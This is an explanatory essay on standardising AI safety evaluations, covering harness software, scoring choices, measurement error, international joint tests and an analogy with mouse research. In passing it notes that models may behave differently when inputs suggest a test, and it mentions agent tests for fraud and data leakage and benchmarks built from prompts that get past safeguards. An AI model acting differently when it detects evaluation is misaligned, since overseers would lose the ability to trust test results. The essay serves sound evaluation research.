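# Standardised procedures for AI safety evaluation: gains in reliability and the risk of fixing untested assumptions

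## What a safety evaluation pipeline is and which parts are being standardised

An AI safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could cause serious harm. For example, it may test whether the model can break into computer networks or help a novice make a chemical weapon, or whether the model tends to act against its instructions. The companies that build large language models run these tests, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, restrict it or add safeguards.

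Teams have mostly built AI safety tests in their own way. Two teams can report different figures for the same model on the same questions because one allowed more attempts, supplied better tools or marked more leniently. Standardisation means settling such choices in advance, in writing or in software, so that others can repeat a test and compare the results. This makes scores easier to trust, but everyone who adopts a procedure also takes on its assumptions about the task, including those that nobody has checked.

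### One test from start to finish

An evaluation pipeline is the sequence of steps that starts with choosing what to test and ends with comparing a score with a threshold. For example, a government institute might use one to find out whether a new model could break into a small firm's computer network without human help. A procedure is one complete set of choices for the pipeline.

The institute starts with its objective, or reason for testing, which is to advise on whether the developer should restrict access to the model. Next it defines the construct, the ability or tendency that the test should measure, as distinct from the score. Evaluators can build tasks around "finding and exploiting known types of flaw on a network of up to five machines, starting without a password", but "hacking ability" is too loose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's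 *Best Practice* guide, which institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued in July 2026, puts both steps before choosing a test and advises evaluators to state what their construct leaves out.

To run the test, the institute needs a harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and records what it does. UK AISI's harness, Inspect, is open-source. In the documentation, UK AISI describes an Inspect evaluation as a combination of a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

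The dataset is typically a table with a column of inputs and a column of targets. In the hacking test, an input might contain a server's address and an instruction to retrieve the contents of a hidden file. The target is the text in that file.

The solver is whatever produces an answer. It can be a single call to the model. For hacking tasks, the institute would use an agent, a loop in which the model chooses a tool, receives the output and chooses again, working in a sandbox that should isolate it from real systems. Prompts, tools and settings all affect how well the model performs, and elicitation means adjusting them so that the test shows what the model can do. If an institute rewrites its prompt until the score on some tasks goes up, and then reports that score, it has partly fitted the prompt to those tasks. The Network therefore recommends three separate sets: two to five items for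 exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% that evaluators don't use until the final run. With 200 tasks, that could leave 40 for the reported figure. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of tasks matters more than the share.

The harness then runs the model five times on each of the 40 tasks, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A grader, called a scorer in Inspect, marks every attempt. It can be a person, a program or another language model. If the answer is a hidden string, a program that compares text is enough. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a language model, and the Network advises them to check its marks against human judgements on a representative sample.

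The next step is to combine the 200 marks into one score. Suppose the model solves ten tasks on all five attempts, twenty tasks on one attempt in five, and the last ten never. The mean success rate is 70 out of 200, or 35%. If a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the score is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If most attempts must succeed, the score is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The right choice depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. An attacker who can retry easily needs only one success, while someone who wants to know whether the model works dependably would look at the mean or the majority score.

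The final steps are the threshold and the decision. If the institute agreed beforehand to raise an alarm at 50%, one way of combining the marks triggers it and the other two do not, even though the model and the logs are the same. A procedure effect is the part of a score that comes from how evaluators ran the test rather than from the model. Real thresholds are usually less precise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and METR's original 2024 review found capability thresholds in every policy it studied, covering matters such as a model's potential to facilitate cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Someone still has to judge how a percentage on forty tasks relates to such a threshold.

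### What AISI requires and what it only recommends

AISI has made parts of this pipeline mandatory for tests entering its suite for autonomous systems, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), written when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute, lists the requirements. Developers must build the test in Inspect, follow a template for files and metadata, and make the scoring fully automatic. They must include a log in which a person or a leading model completes at least one sample, run the test on a leading model and read the logs for faults, and write software tests for any custom tool or scorer. They must also insert a unique string of characters so that AISI can later detect whether the test has ended up in a model's training data.

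Black and colleagues also give a longer list of optional recommendations. They recommend a pass-or-fail main score, Inspect's basic agent unless a custom one would materially improve performance, and language-model grading only for matching answers against known correct ones. They advise developers to measure one ability per test, to make the test hard enough to stay useful for 12 to 24 months, and to ask an expert in the field how they would do the task. They warn that developers who don't consult an expert risk severely underestimating what an agent can do.

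The obligatory requirements mostly concern whether the software runs and whether AISI can maintain it, while the advice on measuring the right thing is voluntary. This is probably because a script can check a file structure but not whether an expert's account of the job shaped the task. The main exception is automatic scoring, which is obligatory and limits what a test can be about. The Network warns that automating can push evaluators towards constructs that a machine can easily score, and asks them to make the decision to automate as an explicit step.

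### Reproducibility and two kinds of validity

Reproducibility is the degree to which others who follow the same procedure get the same result. Suppose one of the hacking tasks requires the model to look something up on a live website. If the site's owner rearranges the pages, the same model could fail the task next month. Black and colleagues therefore recommend replacing such resources with a static copy. The Network points out that how providers batch requests can still make a model's outputs differ between runs, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should remove random choice of words.

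Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. Inspect's demonstration dataset illustrates how a test can fall short of this. The dataset is named "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what other people believe, and UK AISI prints two sample rows. In one, a pair of boots starts in the bathtub, Chloe moves it to the pantry, and the question is where the boots were at the beginning. In the other, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left, and the question is where Hannah will look for it. A model can answer both by tracking the object, since Hannah moved the sweater herself and knows where it is. Asking where Noah will look would require theory of mind, because he last saw the sweater in the bucket. Two rows are too few to judge the dataset, and AISI uses it only to show how the software works. AISI's code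 prompts the model to reason step by step and criticise its own answer, and uses another language model as grader. Many laboratories could run this procedure and get identical scores, but if the questions were all like these two, the scores would be weak evidence that a model can reason about beliefs.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. The invented network has no security staff, so a model that does well there might set off an alarm within minutes at a firm that monitors its systems. The score would then overstate the danger. It could also understate the danger if real attackers would give the model better tools and more time than the institute did. Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. According to the Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal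 validity, external validity and reproducibility.

### Four things that go by the name of standard

People use the word "standard" for shared software, shared test sets, prescribed procedures and reporting standards, and an argument for adopting one of these often doesn't support adopting another.

Inspect is the leading example of shared evaluation software. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) reports that more than 240 people have contributed code and that a companion project offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR has built its evaluation platform on it. Shared software like this standardises how a test runs and what gets logged. In principle, users can still choose the tasks, prompts and scoring, although many will presumably keep a default agent unless they have a reason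 to change it.

A shared test set fixes the questions and usually the answers. An example from October 2026 is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which the company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale tested roughly 30 models on it, and the best reached about 67% accuracy, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the data private because models can learn a widely distributed test. For the same reason, the July 2026 evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs models on data that their developers never see, with common metrics and scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has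 warned against overinterpreting the early results, because the programme still has few datasets and tasks.

Prescribed procedures specify how to run a test, including how to split the items, how many attempts to allow and how to check a grader. Because they can apply to every step of the pipeline, a wrong assumption could do the most damage there. Current procedures are largely voluntary guidance, though NIST is also drafting text on AI testing to fit the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

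A reporting standard sets out what evaluators disclose about a test without changing the test itself. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes one that combines reporting with pre-registration, in which evaluators commit to their plans before they collect data. UK AISI's February 2026 post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the members of the Network call report templates an effective aid to transparency, but that participants could not agree on how flexible a template should be.

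### Who is writing them

In the United States, a centre within NIST does this work. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. On 30 January 2026 the centre released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, which are tests with fixed tasks and automatic scoring. The draft is meant for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators, and has three parts (objectives and choice of benchmark, running the test, analysis and reporting), according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST took comments until 31 March and asked, among other things, which practices were already established and which were only emerging.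 No final version seems to have followed, as the Network's July guide still links to the draft.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They matter in the hacking test because a model that always solved the same fourteen tasks and never the other twenty-six would also have a mean of 35%, yet a defender would know exactly which attacks to prepare for. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and calls its findings preliminary.

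NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment from August to 6 October, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments for their own purposes. It standardises how tests are built but allows the tests themselves to differ.

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first guide, from July, builds on the NIST draft and adds advice on elicitation and on what to hold constant between models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guide as support for third-party evaluators. The guide covers only existing tests that are graded automatically, and mostly tests of capabilities. It leaves out agents, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards), propensities (how likely a model is to behave in some way),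 studies of how much a model helps human users, and the interpretation of results. These are a large part of what people want from a safety evaluation. The guide doesn't cover the step from a score to a decision. It also doesn't cover the invented hacking test, which involves an agent, although the Network notes that many of the guide's practices carry over to such tests. The members plan to address agents next.

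On 12 October 2026, UK AISI widened its guidance on models to cover building them as well as testing them. "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development" sets out which technical practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them.

These bodies are writing rules for a field that lacks a stable scientific consensus, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which also notes that most AI risk-management standards were written for narrow systems that do one job. Few people would object to a rule that evaluators record the model's version number. A rule about which agent to use, or how to combine five attempts into one score, needs more justification because it changes the score and may change the decision. Which steps of the pipeline should a standard fix, and what evidence should standards bodies have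 before fixing them?

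## What a shared procedure does to measurement error

A shared procedure makes it easier to compare two models, because any error it adds equally to both scores cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one from the other. That error remains when the evaluator compares a single model's score with a threshold. Safety evaluations require both kinds of comparison, and a short calculation illustrates how differently standardisation affects them.

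### A worked example

Suppose that a model's score on the invented hacking test is the sum of four parts:

score = true level + common procedure effect + model-specific procedure effect + sampling noise

The true level is the average score the model would get across all the procedures a competent evaluator might reasonably choose. The common procedure effect raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. For example, a generous time limit would help almost any model. The model-specific procedure effect helps or hurts one model, perhaps because the harness uses a tool-call format that the model's developer happened to train it on. Sampling noise is chance variation in which forty tasks ended up in the test and in how the model's attempts turned out.

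The standard deviation is the usual measure of an error's typical size. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation. This example uses illustrative standard deviations of 6 points for the common procedure effect, 3 for the model-specific one and 2 for sampling noise. Independent errors partly offset each other, so their standard deviations are combined by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7 points. A comparison of two models contains errors from both scores, which doubles any term under the root that does not cancel.

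| Judgement | How the institutes test | Calculation | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two models | A different procedure for each model | √(2 × (36 + 9 + 4)) | 9.9 |
| Difference between two models | One shared procedure | √(2 × (9 + 4)) | 5.1 |
| Difference between two models | One shared procedure, unlimited test items | √(2 × 9) | 4.2 |
| Difference between two models | Four shared procedures, same total of items | √(2 × (9/4 + 4)) | 3.5 |
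| Level of one model | One procedure | √(36 + 9 + 4) | 7.0 |
| Level of one model | Four procedures, same total of items | √(36/4 + 9/4 + 4) | 3.9 |
| Gap between two laboratories testing one model | Both repeat the same procedure | √(2 × 4) | 2.8 |

Sharing a procedure requires little beyond agreement and nearly halves the error in a comparison. If one model is truly five points better than another, institutes that use different procedures will rank the two in the wrong order about 31% of the time, while institutes that share a procedure will do so about 16% of the time. If both models also attempt the same tasks, some of the sampling noise cancels, so that second figure would be a little lower.

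Adding test items cannot reduce the error below 4.2 points, because the procedure favours one of the models on every new task. Splitting the original number of items across four shared procedures lowers the error to 3.5 points, with a wrong ranking about 8% of the time, because a harness that suits one model can offset a harness that suits the other.

Sharing a procedure does not help determine whether a model is above a threshold. A model with a true level of 57 has about a 16% chance of scoring below an alarm set at 50 under any single procedure, whether or not other evaluators use that procedure. Under four procedures, the chance is about 4%.

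The results of two laboratories that use the single procedure will typically differ by only 2.8 points. Suppose the procedure understates every model's level by nine points. Both laboratories will report something near 48 for a model whose true level is 57, and each will probably take the other's result as confirmation. Repeating the measurement can reveal sampling noise and slips in carrying out the procedure, but it can't reveal an error in the procedure they share.

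### How large the effects are in AI tests

Evaluators have better methods for sampling noise than for other kinds of measurement error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that someone might have written instead. Estimates of generalised accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions the test's builders happened to pick. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't show which is better at that kind of question.

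Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating both quantities, using 22 AI models and three public benchmarks. They recommend considering the generalised linear mixed model, which uses an AI model's ability and a question's difficulty to predict whether the answer will be right, and treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population. It gave roughly the same estimates of generalised accuracy as plain averaging, with narrower margins of error, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

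The method also shows where the noise comes from. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set is about small tables of penguin data, and the other is about whether arguments are logically valid. When a question was repeated, the models answered more consistently on the penguin set than on the logic set, but their results varied more from one penguin question to the next. An evaluator with money to spare should probably write more penguin questions and run the logic questions more often.

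All of this variation in the worked example is sampling noise, and the margins of error don't include the effect of using another prompt or harness. NIST acknowledges in its draft on automated benchmarks that the statistics may not account for prompt format or the test environment, though either can shift results randomly or systematically. Princeton University quotes this passage in its comment.

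The most direct evidence on procedure effects comes from *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It reports a pilot in October and November 2024 in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The UK and US figures had margins of about half a point, so noise can't explain the gap. The institutes shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

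This case complicates the advice to average over several procedures. The average of the three original figures is 93.7%, which is lower than any of the three final ones. Evaluators should fix a plain fault in a procedure rather than average over it. But the institutes noticed this fault because they had built their tests separately and got different answers. If all three had run Singapore's original script, they would presumably have agreed on about 90% and had no reason to look for a fault.

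On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the institutes followed the same broad strategy but deliberately wrote different prompts. The scores combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time tuning the prompt, and got 82.7. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the two procedure effects combined in the worked example. Three scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and with only one model in the pilot, there is no way to tell how much of the spread would have affected every model alike.

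A later exercise included two models and changed one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, which they call E and F, on hacking challenges from two public sets, InterCode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder ones). The models made ten attempts at each task. The results on InterCode under three prompts were:

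| Prompt | Model E | Model F | E's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 56.5% | 11.0 |
| Extra instructions to reason in steps | 62.0% | 55.6% | 6.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a worked example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 12.0 |

The extra reasoning instructions lowered E's score by over five points and F's by less than one, which is consistent with a procedure effect that varies by model. Some of the change is noise, however. Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the runs together and found no significant effect from the prompt or from removing one of the agent's tools. The choice of task set mattered far more than any setting they varied.

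Temperature was the exception. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39% as temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while F's hardly changed. (The list of key findings at the end of the report swaps the two models, but E is the sensitive one in both the analysis and the statistical model.) A drop of that size would probably put E behind F. The likely cause is that F's other settings, unlike E's, already ruled out very improbable words. A standard that fixed the temperature at 1.15 for every model would look fair but would affect these two quite differently. In another part of the exercise, South Korea's institute varied a third model's temperature from 0 to 1 in tests of fraud and data leakage and found no significant difference.

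Faults in the test environment also affected the two models unequally. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 40% of F's failed attempts on InterCode and 13% of E's. One task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Most tasks with such faults could still be solved another way, so the faults might not lower a stronger model's score, in which case the effect of the procedure would depend on the ability the test is supposed to measure.

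These results do not show that settings seldom matter. Seah and colleagues tried only two new prompts, and report that their margins of error stayed wide. Removing a tool was also a mild change, because the underlying software stayed on the machine. The models were soon running Python from the command line, or commands from Python, though without the Python tool they used many times more text to solve the InterCode tasks. Doubling the text allowance from 2.5 to 5 million tokens added almost no successes, but more capable models might have used the extra text.

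In the Princeton researchers' tests, agents often coped with real technical failures such as timeouts, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail or act differently. This is compatible with the more reassuring result of the joint exercise. If a new wording turns some successes into failures and about as many failures into successes, the average barely changes, even though the model now succeeds at different tasks.

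Graders add their own error. In the fraud and leakage tests, two language models marked agents' behaviour in nine languages, and people marked the same transcripts. One grader disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The graders were usually too lenient, but their error varied, which makes it harder to manage. Both were stricter than people in Mandarin, and in Farsi one of them was mostly too lenient about fraud but more often too strict about leaks. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, which covers a later exercise, attributes such inconsistencies to differing opinions on a task and its context, so the human marks are also open to dispute.

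The joint exercises also show that results are hard to compare when procedures differ. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025) describes the previous round, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In that round's conversational tests, pass rates reached about 99%. In the later agent tests, the best rates for any combination of model and type of risk were around 60% to 70%. Seah and colleagues think this may mean that safety is harder to achieve in agents, but they can't say how much of the drop is real because the models, topics and amounts of data also changed between the rounds.

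The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same only if the aim is to compare how models respond to them, because a model's results with a prompt that suits it badly are little guide to what it could do with a better one. This advice seems right but incomplete. A common grader removes differences in leniency from a comparison, but as the Farsi results suggest, it can still favour a model whose mistakes are of the kind it overlooks.

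### The standardisation fallacy in animal research

Nobody seems to have tested the whole trade-off in AI, but biologists have tested something close to it with mice. Animal researchers traditionally keep strain, age, food and housing as uniform as they can. Uniform animals respond more alike, so an experiment needs fewer of them to detect an effect. Researchers also assumed that uniformity would make results repeatable in other laboratories. Hanno Würbel, an animal-welfare scientist at the University of Bern, calls this assumption the standardisation fallacy. An animal's response to a treatment depends on noise, smells, gut bacteria and the people who handle it, and these differ between laboratories even when the protocol is the same. An experiment measures the effect under its own conditions, and narrowing those conditions makes the result less likely to hold elsewhere.

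In a classic 1999 study, John Crabbe and colleagues gave several strains of mice the same behavioural tests in three North American laboratories. According to a later review, *Can animal data predict human outcome?*, they tried to standardise everything they could think of. The mice came from the same supplier on the same day, and the experimenters wore the same kind of gloves. The laboratories still got different results, especially where the genetic effects were small. *The Snark was a Boojum* adds that strain differences were consistent for general movement and for liking tasty drinks, but not for anxiety-related behaviour, where even the direction of a difference could change between sites.

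Crabbe's study showed that standardising does not guarantee agreement, but not that varying the conditions works better. Helene Richter, Würbel and colleagues tested that idea in 2009 by regrouping the animals in existing data so that some groups mixed conditions and others did not. The uniform groups gave more spurious results. Critics objected that the analysis was retrospective and that mixing conditions might be impractical. In response, the team ran four new experiments in which they varied only two factors, and reported almost perfect reproducibility.

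The result was much weaker when they tried it across real laboratories. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, had six laboratories test 64 mice each, half from one inbred strain and half from another. In the uniform half of the experiment, every mouse was 12 weeks old and had nesting material in its cage. In the mixed half, some mice were 8 weeks old and others 16, and the cages held either a shelter or a climbing frame. The laboratories recorded 29 measures from five behavioural tests to see whether the difference between the strains was the same in every laboratory.

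The difference between the two strains varied slightly less between laboratories in the half of the study that mixed ages and cage contents. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.049), and not significant once the analysis accounted for the cages' positions on the rack (p = 0.076). The laboratories disagreed far more than chance would explain in both halves. Even in the mixed half, one strain explored a new object for longer than the other in Giessen and for less time in Zürich. Richter and colleagues concluded that varying age and cage contents was not enough to overcome the large differences between laboratories. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by trying ten wordings of a prompt when most of the error comes from the tools or the grader.

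Dividing an experiment among several laboratories looks more promising. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, ran simulations based on 440 published studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. They began with 50 studies of cooling as a treatment for stroke in rodents. The combined estimate from these studies was a 47.8% reduction in brain damage, which the simulation treated as the true effect. They simulated an experiment with 24 animals, using the averages and spreads from one randomly chosen study, and checked whether its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect. They repeated this 100,000 times, and did the same with the 24 animals divided between two, three or four laboratories.

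| Laboratories sharing 24 animals | Interval contains the true effect | Experiment misses the effect altogether |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

The 95% confidence interval contained the true value less than half the time. Using more animals in a single laboratory made this worse, because the interval narrowed around a result specific to that laboratory. Most of the improvement from using more laboratories came from adding a second one. The intervals for the other 12 treatments showed the same pattern.

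The same thing happens in the worked example. An evaluator who allows only for sampling noise would report a 95% interval of about four points either side of the score. With a total error of seven points, that interval contains the model's true level only about 42% of the time. If the evaluator runs four times as many tasks, the interval narrows to about two points either side and contains the true level only about 23% of the time.

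Spreading a small experiment over several laboratories can make it more likely to miss an effect. With 12 animals in total, using three laboratories raised the share of missed effects from 30% to 36%. Voelkl and colleagues suggest using several laboratories only when a single one would have enough animals to detect the effect at least 80% of the time. Their result also depends on treating the average over the published studies as the true effect. A design that averages over several of those studies was bound to come closer to that figure, and if the published studies exaggerate the benefit, the simulation does too. They acknowledge the possible bias but know of no evidence that correcting it would reduce the differences between studies.

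Researchers still have reasons to standardise. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility*, a review about gut bacteria in mice, explains that standardisation keeps outside factors from distorting a result, saves animals and makes institutions easier to compare. Other researchers have looked for ways to add variation without more laboratories. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* spreads one experiment over several dates, and *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy* divides it into batches. *Meta-analysis of variation suggests that embracing variability improves both replicability and generalizability* argues for variation more generally.

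### Where the comparison with AI tests holds and where it fails

The same statistics apply to animal experiments and AI evaluations. Crabbe's laboratories measured different gaps between two strains because the conditions affected one strain more than the other. Three prompts gave three different gaps between models E and F for the same reason. Adding animals or test items under the same conditions can't correct this.

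Evaluators can copy software almost exactly, which biologists cannot do with a laboratory, so two institutes that run the same code on the same version of a model should get nearly the same score. This makes standardisation much more successful in AI than it was with mice, but it also makes errors harder to spot. Biologists learned that their conditions mattered because their results kept failing to replicate. If an AI test has a hidden flaw in its harness, its results will still replicate very well, so failed replications will not reveal the flaw.

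Conditions are also easier to vary with an AI model than with a mouse, which can't be both 8 and 16 weeks old in the same experiment and remembers the last maze. Evaluators can run the same model under every procedure, starting afresh each time. If they put ten models through five procedures, they could separate the effect a procedure has on all models from its effect on particular ones, and replace the invented 6 and 3 with measurements. A mixed-effects model like the one Keller and colleagues use for questions could in principle include procedures as well.

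But four procedures give the full gain only if they are independent. Teams borrow each other's code, and four harnesses might all use the same default agent. If half of the variance in the common procedure effect comes from something all four share, the error in one model's level is 5.4 points instead of 3.9. Four procedures also take more work to build than one, and if evaluators have less time to debug each, they may introduce faults like the one in Singapore's maths test.

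A more basic difference is what the evaluators want to know. Medical researchers usually want to know a drug's effect under typical conditions, so an average over laboratories is a sensible target. In the hacking test, an institute may care more about what a skilled attacker could get out of the model. Suppose the model scores 30%, 35%, 35% and 60% under four procedures. The average of 40% is below the 50% alarm threshold, but it is misleading because an attacker would use the procedure that reaches 60%, so the highest score is the one that matters. The institute would still have to confirm that score on the tasks it had held back.

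Varying prompts and harnesses also leaves the tasks unchanged. If all four procedures use the same forty tasks, and those tasks omit something real attackers have to do, all four scores will be wrong in the same direction.

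## Assumptions fixed by the choice of tasks and scoring

A score supports a conclusion about danger only if several inferences hold, and each inference rests on an assumption. Suppose an institute is worried about the threat that someone without laboratory training could use a language model to produce a dangerous virus. The construct it chooses to measure is the model's ability to give a novice useful laboratory advice. It can't let novices make dangerous viruses, so it picks a safer and cheaper proxy task that it expects to correlate with the construct, such as a set of written questions about virology. It then needs a correct answer to every question and a scoring rule that turns the marks into a number.

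| Inference | Assumption | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| From threat to construct | Novices fail mainly because they lack advice that a model could give | Watching novices work and recording where they get stuck |
| From construct to proxy task | A model that answers written questions well also helps people in a laboratory | Trials of people with and without help, using models with different scores |
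| From proxy task to correct answer | The answer key accepts every right answer and no wrong one | Independent experts who review both the failures and the passes |
| From marks to score | The rule for counting attempts suits the decision | Recomputing the score under other defensible rules |

Few people have run a laboratory trial, probably because it takes months, whereas an evaluator who has kept the logs can recompute a score in minutes.

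### Which threats get a test

Test builders mostly choose threats they already understand. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and sorted them by how far people had anticipated and understood the risk. In 170 of them (81%), the builders had defined the risk and its triggers in advance, for example with a fixed list of prompts known to get past safeguards. Another 33 searched for new versions of a familiar risk, often by having software vary the prompts. Five dealt with problems that machine-learning researchers had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored, such as worse performance on inputs unlike the training data. Only two looked for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

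The 81% is partly unavoidable, because nobody can write a question about a danger they haven't thought of. The count also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every laboratory uses. A more avoidable failing is that the builders of only 72 benchmarks (34%) specified which risks they had left out. Without that information, a reader can easily mistake a good score on a list of known dangers for a finding that a model is safe in general. A standards body that makes such a list mandatory also limits the threats that count to those its builders had included when they finished writing it.

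### Written questions and laboratory work

Researchers have directly tested whether models that do well on written biology questions also help people do laboratory work. Leading models outperform experts on several sets of questions about protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose the models for their scores on biology question sets and used versions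 without safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

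This result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because far fewer people finished than the team had planned for. It had expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. If access to a model had doubled the odds of finishing, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

Other results slightly favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059), and the group with models finished about six days sooner. The team also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models got through 21 of them. In an analysis added afterwards, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.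 A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a tenfold one is very unlikely for these models and users.

The models helped much less than an evaluator would have expected by assuming that a model which beats experts on virology questions gives every novice an expert's help. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. First, experts write the questions in technical language, and they may notice a model's wrong answer and ask again, while a novice may not. In the DNA task, people who used the models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often produced incorrect sequences and named the wrong reagents. The second explanation is that participants didn't get the best out of the models. For instance, 40% of them never uploaded a picture. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups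 rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what novices lack is easier to learn by watching.

The trial shows that a high score on question sets does not establish that a model greatly helps novices. It can't show whether higher-scoring models help more, because the researchers chose only models with high scores. Testing that would take several groups of novices, each using a model from a different part of the scale. A question set might be a poor guide to the absolute level of danger and still indicate which of two models is more dangerous. It might also be a better measure of the threat from trained biologists, who can correct a model's mistakes and so might get more from the same model than novices do.

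Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. All the models date from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The tasks were easier in some ways than what an attacker would face, because the laboratory was already equipped and the DNA assembly was simplified, but harder in others, because an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and practise with the models for more than the four hours of training that participants received. The trial is therefore still a proxy, though a much closer one than a written test.

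A question set is probably easiest to defend as a first screen. If a model can't answer the questions after serious attempts at elicitation, it is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. A high score is a reason to run a more realistic test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly describes automated tests as valuable for screening, alongside periodic human review.

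### When the answer key is wrong

Even with a realistic task, someone has to decide which answers are right. This is also true of programming, where answers seem easy to check because a program either works or it doesn't. SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. Software then runs tests that the model never sees, which the project's developers wrote when they fixed the same problem. This scoring assumes that the tests accept any correct fix.

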